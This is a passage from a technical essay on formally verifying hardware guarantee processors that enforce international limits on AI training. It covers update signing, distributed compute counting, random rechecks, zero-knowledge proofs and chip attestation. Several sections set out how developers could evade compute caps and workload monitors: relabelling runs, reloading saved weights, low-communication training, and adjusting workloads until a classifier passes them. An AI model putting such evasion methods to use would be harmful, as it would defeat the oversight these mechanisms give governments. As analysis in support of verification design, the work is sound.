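Some tasks also check only whether a function can ever return a particular code, so solving them proves nothing about security. The tools solved all 13 tasks for one key-configuration function, 5 of 10 for the function that produces measurement reports for attestation, and 5 of 25 for one that reclaims memory.

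Many failures came from how the tools handled firmware code, not from difficult mathematics. Firmware often reads the same few bytes as several different types of data, because many operations share a small number of hardware registers. Several tools could not parse code that did this, so they never began the analysis. Others mishandled instructions about the exact layout of data in memory. Tool makers can fix these faults, and *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) reports that several are doing so. Removing code that is irrelevant to the property being checked offers a larger gain. For one input check, this cut the analysis time from more than an hour to a few seconds.

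A firmware analyser that gives a wrong answer is worse than one that gives no answer. Huang, an Intel researcher who took part in the study, describes test cases meant to catch analysers that silently give incorrect results. Two rival governments that run the same faulty analyser will get the same wrong answer and may take their agreement as confirmation. They can avoid this by using proofs that a small independent checker can confirm, or by running analysers built by different teams.

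Later work with Princeton University dealt with the order in which programs call the functions. To set up a protected virtual machine, the server must create it, configure its key, add memory pages and initialise it, in that sequence. Each function may be correct alone and still leave the system in a state that the next one doesn't expect. The researchers first proved a contract for each function $f_i$: if condition $P_i$ holds before the call, $Q_i$ holds after it. They then discarded the function's code and checked the sequence using the contracts alone, which requires in essence that

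$$Q_i\Rightarrow P_{i+1}$$

at every step. This succeeded for all eight sequences they tried, covering 25 functions. Without the contracts, every sequence ran past a two-hour limit. The start of a guarantee processor, from first instruction to loaded keys, is a sequence of the same kind and a good deal shorter.

Neither study shows that secrets stay secret. Beyer and colleagues left information flow and interactions between virtual machines running at the same time for future work because the tools were not ready. Automatic analysis of production firmware can already confirm many of the checks on incoming requests, but the evidence for key secrecy still comes mainly from long manual proofs like those for seL4 and Arm. Huang calls verifying real firmware "not a solved problem" and a significant research challenge.

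### Who may approve an update

The update check is small enough to work through in full. Petrie and Aarne print pseudocode for a device that accepts new firmware if at least $k$ of $n$ authorised parties have signed it. Slightly shortened, it runs:

```
approve(update, signatures, table, k):
    h = SHA256(update)
    counted = empty set
    for each (name, sig) in signatures:
        if name not in table: skip
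        if name in counted: skip
        if verify(h, sig, table[name]):
            add name to counted
            if size(counted) >= k: return YES
    return NO
```

SHA256 computes a short fingerprint of the update, and `table` lists the public key of each authorised party under that party's name. In words, the specification is that the function returns YES exactly when at least $k$ different names in the table come with a valid signature on this update. In symbols, write $u$ for the update, $S$ for the submitted pairs of names and signatures, $T$ for the table and $h(u)$ for the fingerprint. For every $k\ge 1$,

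$$\text{approve}(u,S,T,k)=\text{YES}\iff\bigl|\{\,i\in\text{names}(T):\exists s.\;(i,s)\in S\wedge\text{verify}(h(u),s,T(i))\,\}\bigr|\ge k.$$

The proof relies on the fact that, throughout the loop, `counted` holds exactly the authorised names that have come with a valid signature so far. This is true at the start, when the set is empty, and each round either adds one name that qualifies or changes nothing. If the set reaches $k$ names, the function returns YES, which is correct because any remaining pairs could only make the set larger. If the loop runs to its end, fewer than $k$ names qualify, so NO is correct. The "exactly when" condition also rules out a function that always returns NO.

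A proof checker would accept this, and the device would still be open to attack.

This function shares a gap with the simpler `approve` function. Neither the code nor the specification mentions a version number, so an owner who kept an old release with a known security hole, along with its signatures, can submit it again. Petrie and Aarne know this and list rollback protection as a separate requirement for the guarantee processor, with the version number held in secure memory. But someone could prove the printed function and announce that the update process is verified without ever proving the rollback protection.

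A duplicate key in the table can also weaken the approval rule. Suppose the table lists five names and any three can approve an update. If one government's key appears under both its ministry and its research institute, that key counts as two approvals because the specification counts names. The government then needs one partner instead of two. The duplicate could be a clerical error, or someone could add it deliberately, since an approved update can change the table.

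The parties sign only the firmware's fingerprint, which leaves a subtler gap. If they sign a relaxed version for test devices, and those devices share a table with the ones in data centres, the signatures are valid on both kinds of device.

A repaired specification has to describe the device as well as the function. Let $c$ be the version now installed, $d$ the device's type and $K$ the set of authorised public keys. The parties sign a message $m=(d,w,h(u))$ that binds the type, the new version number $w$ and the fingerprint together. With $S$ now simply the submitted signatures, the device installs $u$ exactly when

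$$w>c\;\;\wedge\;\;\bigl|\{\,p\in K:\exists s\in S.\;\text{verify}(m,s,p)\,\}\bigr|\ge k,\qquad 1\le k\le|K|.$$

Afterwards the installed code and version must be $(u,w)$ if the device accepted the update, and must be unchanged if it refused. Because $K$ is a set of keys, a key that appears under two names counts once. To go back to the old code, the parties can sign it again under a higher version number.

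The condition on what happens afterwards catches errors that a yes-or-no function can't show. Another program might alter the update between the check and the installation, so the installer has to work on a copy that only it can write to, and the proof of the update code therefore depends on the proof of isolation. The power may also fail during installation. If the device raises the version number before it finishes writing the new code, it may be left with nothing it is allowed to run. If it writes the code first, it still accepts the old version until it raises the number. One solution is to write the new code to a spare area, check it there, and then change the number in a single step. At start-up, the device runs the copy whose version matches the number. The proof then has to assume that the memory changes the number in one step, which has to be checked by hardware tests.

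Some weaknesses would remain even with a better formula. One government may hold two different keys, and mathematics can't show who holds a key. The parties have to establish who holds each key at registration, probably with witnesses. An owner may also never install the new version, because rollback protection only prevents a return to an older one. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodic licences that name a minimum version, so that an owner with three-month licences could put off an update for at most about three months.

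The theorem also stops applying when the code it describes is replaced. Approved updates may change the list of signers, the number $k$ and the approval function itself. If $k$ parties sign a release whose new function accepts a single signature, the device will install it, as specified. Each party therefore has to run its own proof checker on every release before signing it.

### Where bugs in proved systems turn up

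*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) looked for such errors in three finished systems with machine-checked proofs, each designed to let several computers share data reliably. Code review and testing found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most were where proved code met unproved code, such as the routines that pass data to the network or the disk. The others were in specifications and verification tools.

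Fonseca and colleagues also searched specifically for errors in the proved protocols and found none, although protocols are intricate and a common source of trouble in ordinary distributed systems. The proofs held up where they applied. For flexHEG's updater, the corresponding weak points would be the code that unpacks an incoming update, the driver that writes it to memory and the routine that reads the version number. A team with a limited testing budget should spend most of it on these three parts.

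## Proving the code that monitors AI workloads

A few lines of logic can specify what the update code must do. The monitoring code that runs above it is harder to specify, because someone first has to turn a rule about AI development into a rule about operations on a chip. That works fairly well for a limit on the amount of computation in a training run, but hardly at all for a ban on dangerous models.

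### Four ways to check a workload

Petrie and Aarne describe four methods a guarantee processor could use. The simplest is to keep records for human auditors. At random moments, the device stores a fingerprint of the accelerator's memory. The developer later gives the auditors full copies of the memory that match the fingerprints, along with the code and data needed to understand how each state led to the next. This method exposes trade secrets and takes up a lot of skilled engineers' time. To limit the exposure, the developer could keep the records sealed, like an aircraft's black box, unless something goes wrong.

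Automatic scanning infers what the developer's code is doing from signs such as power use, memory use and traffic between chips, without changing the code.

A declared compute graph lists each operation and data transfer in a job and shows which results feed into which others. The developer's software declares the graph, either in advance or one operation at a time as the job runs, and the device checks that the chips performed those operations and transfers. Advance declaration doesn't suit mixture-of-experts models, which send different pieces of text to different parts of the network, because nobody knows the route until the data arrives.

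In a restricted framework, developers can use the chips only through a fixed set of commands. If no command allows a certain kind of operation, no workload can include it.

| Method | How exact the rule can be | What a proof could certify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records for audit | Exact for the record-keeping; the verdict is a human judgement | The device stores every fingerprint and never alters one | Auditors see secrets |
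| Automatic scanning | Exact for simple totals such as chip-hours; a statistical guess about purpose | The classifier program runs as written | Disguised workloads, false alarms |
| Declared compute graph | Exact, if the rule is a formula about operations and data flow | The checker applies the formula to the whole graph | False declarations; size of the graph |
| Restricted framework | Exact, as a list of permitted commands | No sequence of commands breaks the rule | Developers have to rewrite their code |

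Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research concentrate on graphs declared as the job runs. They estimate that each accelerator would generate about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, so 100,000 accelerators working on one job would add a gigabyte every second. No device could keep a copy of that for long. Each device therefore needs a small running summary that still contains everything the rule depends on, and such a summary exists for a limit on total computation.

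### Counting operations across a cluster

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used $10^{26}$ until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both relied on developers' own reports. A developer with its own data centre could claim that 80 per cent of its computing power was serving customers while all of it was training one model. It could also describe one long run as several unrelated short ones.

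Petrie and Aarne's counting method works as follows:

1. Each accelerator powers down for long enough to lose whatever its memory held.
2. Its interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Everything the accelerator sends carries a copy of its log, which lists every source of computation it knows about and a count for each.
4. When data arrives, the interlock adds any source missing from its own log. For a source already there, it keeps the larger of the two counts.

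Suppose that accelerators A, B and C work on one job. The counts below are in units of $10^{18}$ FLOP.

| Event | A's log | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 4, B performs 3, C performs 2 | A 4 | B 3 | C 2 |
| A sends a result to B | A 4 | A 4, B 3 | C 2 |
| A performs 1 more, B performs 2 more | A 5 | A 4, B 5 | C 2 |
| B sends a result to A and to C | A 5, B 5 | A 4, B 5 | A 4, B 5, C 2 |
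| A performs 1 more and sends a result to C | A 6, B 5 | A 4, B 5 | A 6, B 5, C 2 |
| C performs 3 more | A 6, B 5 | A 4, B 5 | A 6, B 5, C 5 |

C's log adds up to 16 units, the total work the three accelerators did. If each device had kept a single running total and added every incoming total to it, C would have ended with 29, because it would have counted A's first 4 units three times and B's 5 units twice. Keeping only the largest total would undercount. After A's first message, B would record 4 units, although its data depended on 7.

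Keeping a separate count for each accelerator and merging counts by taking the maximum works because each accelerator's operations form a sequence. A message marked "A 4" depends on at most A's first 4 units, and one marked "A 6" on at most its first 6, which include the first 4. No operation belongs to two accelerators, so adding up the maxima counts each operation once. Distributed systems engineers call this structure a vector clock.

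For the theorem, let $L_j(s)$ be the count that accelerator $j$'s log holds for source $s$. Let $W_j(s)$ be the number of counted operations on $s$ that could have influenced anything $j$ now holds, directly or through a chain of messages. At every moment and for every $j$,

$$L_j(s)\ge W_j(s)\ \text{ for all } s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_s L_j(s)\ \ge\ \sum_s W_j(s).$$

The proof shows that the inequality holds after the reset and that every later event preserves it. After the reset, both sides are zero. When $j$ computes, $L_j(j)$ and $W_j(j)$ rise by the same amount. When $j$ receives data from $i$, the new $W_j(s)$ is at most the larger of $W_i(s)$ and the old $W_j(s)$, and the log takes the maximum of the corresponding counts.

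Real code has to preserve the property being proved even though its counters have limited size. An ordinary 8-byte counter of operations would overflow and return to zero after about two and a half hours at an H100's peak rate, so an hour-long test would not reveal the problem. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes for the counter, enough for over a million years at that rate.

The log is sent at the start of a message, but during a long message the accelerator may keep computing while the rest is being sent, so later parts could depend on operations missing from the log. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add an allowance to the local count in advance and halt the message if the accelerator exceeds it. New data would wait until the message had finished. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the excess doesn't build up because the other devices take maxima.

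The log also takes up 28 bytes per source, so a million accelerators need a log of about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but they may be underestimating the overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the output of one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 67 megabytes for a batch of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), so attaching the full log would add over 40 per cent. The log would be less than half a megabyte for the 16,384 chips that trained that model.

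### What the counting theorem assumes

The local counters have to give correct readings. Ansari notes, citing RAND, that H100s already have counters for FLOP, memory accesses and traffic. But they are proprietary, so a rival government would again have to trust the chip maker.

The specification must also define which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer declares a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but the chips perform $1.5\times10^{25}$. Either figure is defensible, depending on whether repeated calculations count. A counter that includes only floating-point operations would also miss training done in integers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained entirely in 8-bit integers, but an agreement that left integers uncounted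 would give developers a reason to try it.

All data must carry its log, so there must be no channel around the interlock. As before, only an inspection of the wiring can establish that no such channel exists.

Data from outside must also be accounted for, because weights saved from an earlier run and loaded from a disk could pass for fresh data with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne propose recording the size and fingerprint of everything that enters. An auditor could then vouch that the data came from people, perhaps after checking a sample, or the device could refuse the data until a set time had passed. Petrie and colleagues mention training only on known, audited datasets as an option.

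The theorem also doesn't cover work that influences a model without sending it any output. Suppose 1,000 accelerators each try to solve a maths problem, and only the one that succeeds sends its solution on for training. The log records one accelerator's work, although finding the solution took the work of all 1,000. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this exception in a footnote, which mentions failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning. The exception deserves more prominence because training on successful attempts is a common way to improve reasoning models.

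### A cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP with a three-month delay

Petrie and Aarne's example is a device that allows workloads of up to $10^{26}$ FLOP and then halts. The interlock has to check the combined total against this limit before it merges an incoming log. Otherwise, two halves of a cluster could each perform $0.9\times10^{26}$ FLOP and combine their results, and the devices would halt only after the combined model existed.

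A developer could still save the weights at the limit and load them into a "new" run, so outside data can be loaded only after a three-month delay. Reaching $10^{27}$ FLOP would take ten runs. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months or more, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the total is 27 months plus the running time.

Suppose that a cluster needs a month for each run, about what 100,000 H100s would take at $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second each. The developer would have its $10^{27}$ FLOP model after ten months without the cap and after 37 months with it. During the waits, the cluster could work on three other models in turn. After 40 months it would have four models of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the same total as without the cap. The cap postpones the first large model by more than two years, which may be what the parties want, but it doesn't reduce the total amount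 of training.

The delay can't apply to all data. A chatbot can't wait three months to receive a user's question, so Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total. The allowance has to be well below the size of a model's weights, about 810 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. But text written by an earlier model can pass on some of that model's abilities while taking up far less space than its weights. An auditor has no exact specification for checking that a text is "human-generated."

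*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists splitting a task into smaller ones as a way around even tamper-proof caps. If the pieces run in parallel, Petrie and Aarne think seconds of delay might be enough to slow evasion meaningfully. This is plausible for ordinary training, where chips exchange gradients at every step. But researchers have been working on methods that communicate much less, and a delay of a few seconds would barely slow a run that exchanged data once an hour. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites one of these methods, DiLoCo, from 2023, and two successors from 2025 and 2026.

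Even a training cap that nobody could evade would limit capability only indirectly. Petrie and Aarne treat Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 as examples of frontier development. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs, about an eighth as many as Meta used for Llama, and export controls had restricted it to a version of the H100 with about half the bandwidth between chips. OpenAI's o1 and o3 improved partly by doing more computation when they answered questions, which a training cap doesn't limit.

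Experts also disagree on how much training compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which cap training compute, one at $10^{24}$ FLOP, one at $10^{25}$ and two at $10^{27}$. The counting theorem holds for all of these limits. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the general point that verifying a limit on operations doesn't establish whether the limit addresses the policy concern.

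### Rechecking a random sample

A declared compute graph is useful only if the declarations are true, so the guarantee processor rechecks a random sample. If it rechecks each operation with probability $p$, independently of the others, it catches at least one of $n$ false operations with probability

$$P=1-(1-p)^n.$$

A guarantee processor that matched one of Blackwell's 192 computing units would have $p=1/192$. It would catch a single false operation about 0.5 per cent of the time, at least one of 100 false operations about 41 per cent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 about 99.5 per cent of the time.

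The formula holds only if the device decides independently whether to recheck each operation. If it instead picked one computing unit and rechecked everything that unit did for an hour, it would still recheck 1/192 of all operations, but a cheat could run all 1,000 false operations on the same unit within the same hour. The chance of catching any of them would then drop from 99.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

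The guarantee processor must also choose unpredictably which results to recheck. To recheck a result, it has to read the accelerator's memory, and the accelerator may detect this. If the accelerator can still correct a false result at that point, the recheck will never expose the falsification. The guarantee processor therefore has to store a fingerprint of each result before drawing the random number that decides which to recheck. A proof can establish that the code always follows this order, but it has to assume that the random number generator is sound. A manufacturer who could predict the generator's output would know which operations it could falsify without detection.

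A developer could cheat with a single false statement, such as declaring that a block of starting weights came from a random number generator when it came from an earlier model. Sampling would miss this more than 99 per cent of the time, so the device should check the entire starting state.

Chips can fail the check even when their operators are honest. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step, so the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(1+10^8)-10^8$ gives 0, while $1+(10^8-10^8)$ gives 1. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest at the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made eight H100s use a fixed order while training a 7-billion-parameter model, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The alternative is to accept small differences, but then cheating can go undetected if it changes the results by less than the tolerance.

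Hardware faults are harder to remove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B suffers between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting a fault. If each error spoils one operation, checking one in 192 operations would find up to about five mismatches in an honest run, and about five if a cheat falsified 1,000 operations. The 99.5 per cent figure is therefore the chance of finding at least one mismatch, which doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

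Rechecking also covers only declared operations. To find undeclared ones, an inspector has to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done in the same period, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes. If some developers repeat half their calculations to save memory and others don't, that comparison has a wide margin of error.

### Rules with no exact specification

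Suppose an agreement restricts reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include DPO in this category, although its inventors presented it as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on stored pairs of better and worse answers. In another common method, the model writes many answers and is then trained on the good ones as if they were ordinary text. This training stage looks the same to a monitor whether the text came from the model or from books.

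Lawyers and engineers could agree on a narrower rule, such as a ban on updates whose size depends on a score given to the model's own output. A checker could test a compute graph against this rule, and engineers could prove the checker correct. But the precision that makes the proof possible also makes the rule easy to avoid, because a developer could do the scoring on other machines and import only the winning answers.

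Whether a model is dangerous depends more on who uses it, what they already know and what defences exist than on the computation itself. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied whether zero-knowledge proofs can cover computations whose correctness depends on an outside source, such as human judgement or a physical experiment. These proofs show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. In a standard idealised model of cryptography, no method can cover all such computations, but a proof becomes possible if the outside source signs each of its answers. A device could then prove that three named laboratories signed low risk scores for a model and that the device applied the agreed threshold correctly, though the parties would still have to trust the laboratories.

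A classifier trained on workloads that people have labelled can predict whether a new one is compliant without a formal definition of compliance. A proof about its program could establish that it never reads outside its memory, that it computes the agreed network exactly, and perhaps that changing a power reading by 1 per cent can't change the classification of a particular log. Even with all of this proved, the program could still classify a forbidden workload as compliant, because no formula defines the correct classification.

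A cheater can exploit such mistakes. Petrie and Aarne expect that an adversary with access to the classifier could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. The adjustments may make the workload less efficient, but the adversary may accept that. Keeping the classifier secret would help, but then the inspected party couldn't check it for hidden surveillance. They also suggest rerunning updated classifiers on old logs, so that a cheater who passes today can't be sure of passing later. This could deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, but it would come too late to stop anyone willing to break the agreement openly.

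Rice's theorem seems to raise a more basic problem. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever trains a model. For any program $P$ that trains no model, we can write a new program that runs $P$ and then trains a model. The new program trains a model exactly when $P$ finishes, so the checker could determine whether each such $P$ finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

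Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much this matters for accelerator workloads, and answer that a device can log operations as they happen. Logging works because a log is a finite list, which a program can check against any precise rule without predicting what other code might do. However, the device finds some violations only after they have begun. This delay hardly matters for a compute cap, because the device can halt at the limit.

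The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker can still refuse any program it can't analyse, or require the developer to supply a proof. A restricted framework without open-ended loops avoids the problem altogether, because every program in it finishes. Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to flexHEG. A rule about danger has a different problem, because danger is not defined precisely enough for an algorithm to decide.

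### Zero-knowledge proofs of the computation itself

A formal proof about monitoring code covers every run of that code, while a zero-knowledge proof covers a single run of a computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that the computation followed a stated procedure without seeing the model or the data, and without trusting the chip that did the work. In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace much of the guarantee processor's checking.

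The main obstacle has been the time it takes to generate proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported figures, including just under 15 minutes for zkLLM, a widely used benchmark, to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving times depend heavily on the set-up. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, while Xia and colleagues measured 48 seconds for a model of that size with a 2,048-token prompt.

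Newer systems are considerably faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model in 41 to 50 times as long as it takes to compute, and the proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. They also cover an integer version of the model, which picks the same next token as the original only 86 per cent of the time. For the two models Solberg tested, though, the integer version's scores on two standard tests were close to the original's.

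According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. It handles a model with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion. Its designers proved the protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but only tested the programs that carry it out, so the cryptography also has a gap between proved design and unproved code.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as still needing research and development. It found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and it describes their cost as orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. The vendors may well still not offer them, but Solberg's figures suggest that the paper is too pessimistic about cost for an auditor who needs to check only a few answers.

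Training is much more expensive to prove. The table gives reported costs, except in the last row, which is an estimate.

| System | What it proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sable, 32 billion parameters | A whole reply from the integer version of a model | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU |
| FlashProve, 401 billion | By default, the next token after a 1,024-token text | About 111 tokens a second in batches of 24, on one H100 |
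| VeriLoRA, 3 to 13 billion | One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| zkLLMPoT, 13 billion | A finished model reaches a claimed score on the auditor's texts | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering part of the calculation |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, 405 billion | A sample of the work in one full training step | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs |

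*zkLLMPoT* (2026) examines only the finished model, so the work it requires doesn't depend on the length of training. This could support a claim about what a model can do, but it wouldn't reveal how much computation was used to train it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the training computation itself. Their figures imply that proving every multiplication in a single training step of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about 170 years. They cut this to seven hours by checking 4,605 random entries in most of the large results. The chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of a result's entries is then about $10^{-20}$, but an error in one entry per million would go undetected more than 99 per cent of the time.

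Verifying a compute cap takes far fewer checks. The developer commits in advance to a maximum, and each proof adds the declared compute for another step to a running total that may not exceed that maximum. A developer that exceeds the cap must understate something to hide it. If it trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ random checks expose it with probability $1-\alpha^{-Q}$, so seven checks catch a doubling 99 per cent of the time. These checks would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run.

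Most of these numbers are projections. The slowdown from fixed-order arithmetic has been measured on a small model, but nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a large language model's full training step in the chip's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one the riskiest part of their plan. They think the plan could lead to a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which they describe as increasingly important at the frontier.

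A zero-knowledge proof also can't show that the chips did only the declared work. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work, and cryptography helps only with the first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore add an independent device that records the traffic between servers. A guarantee processor would do both kinds of check using a small fraction of the accelerator's computing power. Petrie and Aarne describe its result as "a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof", because it reveals only whether the workload passed, but anyone who relies on that result has to trust the hardware that produced it.

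## Signed reports from the chip

A guarantee processor may count every operation correctly, but an inspecting party in another country receives only a file that supposedly came from it. Attestation ties the file to a particular chip and particular code. At best, it shows that the chip loaded that code. It doesn't show whether the code did what a treaty requires, or whether other chips were used to violate it.

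### From a secret in the silicon to a checked report

The process starts with a secret key that should exist only inside the chip. A maker that writes the key in at the factory can keep a copy and sign false reports later. It is safer for the chip to generate its own key and release only the public half, but this requires good randomness. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017), which proves the code of one random number generator correct, describes how a Debian developer removed a line from the OpenSSL library in 2006 and left some keys with about 15 bits of true randomness. An attacker then has only $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possibilities to try. Even code proved correct would produce guessable keys if the hardware supplied almost no randomness. At this stage, the inspecting party knows only that a key exists and has to trust the maker that nobody else holds it.

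While secure boot decides whether each start-up stage may run, measured boot records a fingerprint of each stage before it starts. DICE, an industry standard for measured boot, builds that record into the keys. If $c_0$ is the chip's secret and $F_i$ is the firmware of stage $i$, then in simplified form

$$c_i=\text{KDF}\bigl(c_{i-1},H(F_i)\bigr),$$

where $H$ computes the fingerprint and KDF is a one-way function that derives a new secret. The hardware blocks access to $c_0$ until the next restart. Changing one bit of $F_i$ changes $c_i$ and everything derived from it, so altered firmware ends up with a different signing key. The inspecting party can conclude that a holder of the expected key started from the approved code. It must trust the first stage, which nothing measures. And if an attacker takes over an approved program an hour after start-up, the fingerprint remains the same.

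The inspecting party next sends a challenge, a random number $N$ that it has never used before. The chip includes $N$ in its report, so the owner can't replay a report recorded before the firmware changed. A correct answer shows that the chip produced the report after the challenge arrived, but not that it will run the same firmware the next day. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to cover the time between challenges, including a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. They also suggest challenges at random times, though these may be impossible if the chip has to stay disconnected from outside networks.

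The chip then signs $(N,m,d)$, where $m$ is the list of fingerprints and $d$ is whatever the code reports, such as a total operation count. The signature shows that someone with the secret key produced exactly this report, but not that $d$ is true.

Finally, the inspecting party has to establish whose key it was. The manufacturer's certificate authority holds a root key and uses it, usually through intermediate keys, to certify each chip's public key. The inspecting party checks every signature in this chain, checks that none of the keys has been revoked, and compares $m$ with the fingerprints of the approved firmware. If every check passes, it can conclude that a chip the manufacturer has certified as genuine loaded the approved firmware.

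The certificate authority could also certify a key stored on an ordinary laptop. The laptop could then sign any report, and every check would pass. When China inspected American data centres full of Nvidia chips, it would therefore have to trust Nvidia, a company subject to American law. The United States would be in the same position with reports from Huawei chips.

Baker and colleagues call these problems possibly resolvable. The parties need a way to revoke stolen keys, and the designer must not keep sole authority to sign firmware. If the parties distrust the designer's reference fingerprints, they could create their own by jointly emulating a compliant start-up inside a TEE. If the same designer made the TEE, they would still be relying on that designer, so a small computer guarded by both sides seems a better place to run the emulation. Both governments could also be present when each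 chip creates its key and certify the public key themselves. The manufacturer could then no longer certify keys for nonexistent chips on its own, although an owner could still try to extract a real chip's key by physical attack.

### Proofs about measuring, signing and authentication

DICE* (2021), a verified implementation of DICE by Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, covers the measuring step. They proved that the code computes the right fingerprints and keys, makes no memory errors and avoids certain leaks through timing and the processor's cache. They also verified the code that writes certificates, which is valuable because certificate formats are complicated and often mishandled. On a small commercial microcontroller, DICE* was about as fast and compact as an unverified version. A guarantee processor could use the same design, though the proof assumes that the hardware hides $c_0$.

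VRASED (2019), by De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, verifies how a device answers a challenge. It was designed for very small devices and combines a software routine with a hardware monitor. The routine computes a keyed fingerprint of the device's memory. The monitor resets the device if other code tries to read the key or if anything interrupts the routine. The researchers proved properties of each part, then proved that the two together give a sound attestation. Because VRASED examines memory when the challenge arrives, it can detect some changes made after start-up, which DICE can't. Malicious code that deletes itself before the challenge would still escape detection. The device and its verifier also share one secret key, so either could forge a report. A treaty would need public-key signatures instead, and those would require a new proof.

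Even if the code at both ends is correct, the exchange of messages can have a flaw. Many server components identify themselves through SPDM, a protocol that Nvidia's GPUs use to set up protected sessions. Its only published security analysis was once a three-page section of a white paper. Cremers, Dax and Naska modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a symbolic analysis tool. In a symbolic model, encryption and signatures can't be broken, but the attacker can read, block, replay and alter every message, and open any number of sessions. Tamarin searches for a sequence of messages that breaks a stated property, or proves that none exists.

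A symbolic analysis of SPDM found an attack that combines two of the protocol's modes, one based on certificates and the other on a key that both sides already share. An attacker could open a session in certificate mode, without proving an identity, and close it with the final message of the shared-key mode. The device would then accept the attacker as someone who knew the shared key. Analyzing either mode alone would miss this attack. The researchers carried it out on the protocol's reference software, and it received a severity rating of 9 out of 10. Their repair prevents the modes from mixing, and they proved the repaired protocol secure in the same model. Both the standard and the reference software now include the repair. The proof covers the protocol but not the software that implements it, so a guarantee processor would also need a proof that its code follows the protocol.

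### The dispute over verified libraries

DICE* and VRASED both take cryptographic routines from HACL*, a verified library used in Firefox and Linux. Its proofs cover memory safety and the mathematics of each algorithm. Memory safety alone is a large gain. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) attributed 37.2 per cent of the vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries to memory errors and only 27.2 per cent to cryptographic errors.

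Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of HACL*'s developers, describes its record in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). About 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of C are unverified. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code, for example where it handles byte order on different processors. *Point Intervention* (2024) reports that Mozilla still tests the verified code in its own library, including for timing leaks.

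Bhargavan's article responded to a dispute about newer libraries from Cryspen, also known as CE Labs, where he works. In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of the security firm Symbolic Software published a paper on the encryption library hpke-rs and on libcrux, which includes the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The current version of the paper, *Verification Theatre* (2026), lists 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The table shows all four vulnerabilities in specifications or proofs and some of those in unverified code.

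| Fault | Where it lay | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong byte order on some processors | Unverified code | Decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption |
| Message counter returns to zero | Unverified code | Repeated nonces, which can expose messages or allow forgeries |
| Missing check on a received public key | Unverified code | An attacker can force a predictable session key |
| Two departures from the ML-DSA standard | Unverified signature-checking code | Non-standard signature checking; since fixed |
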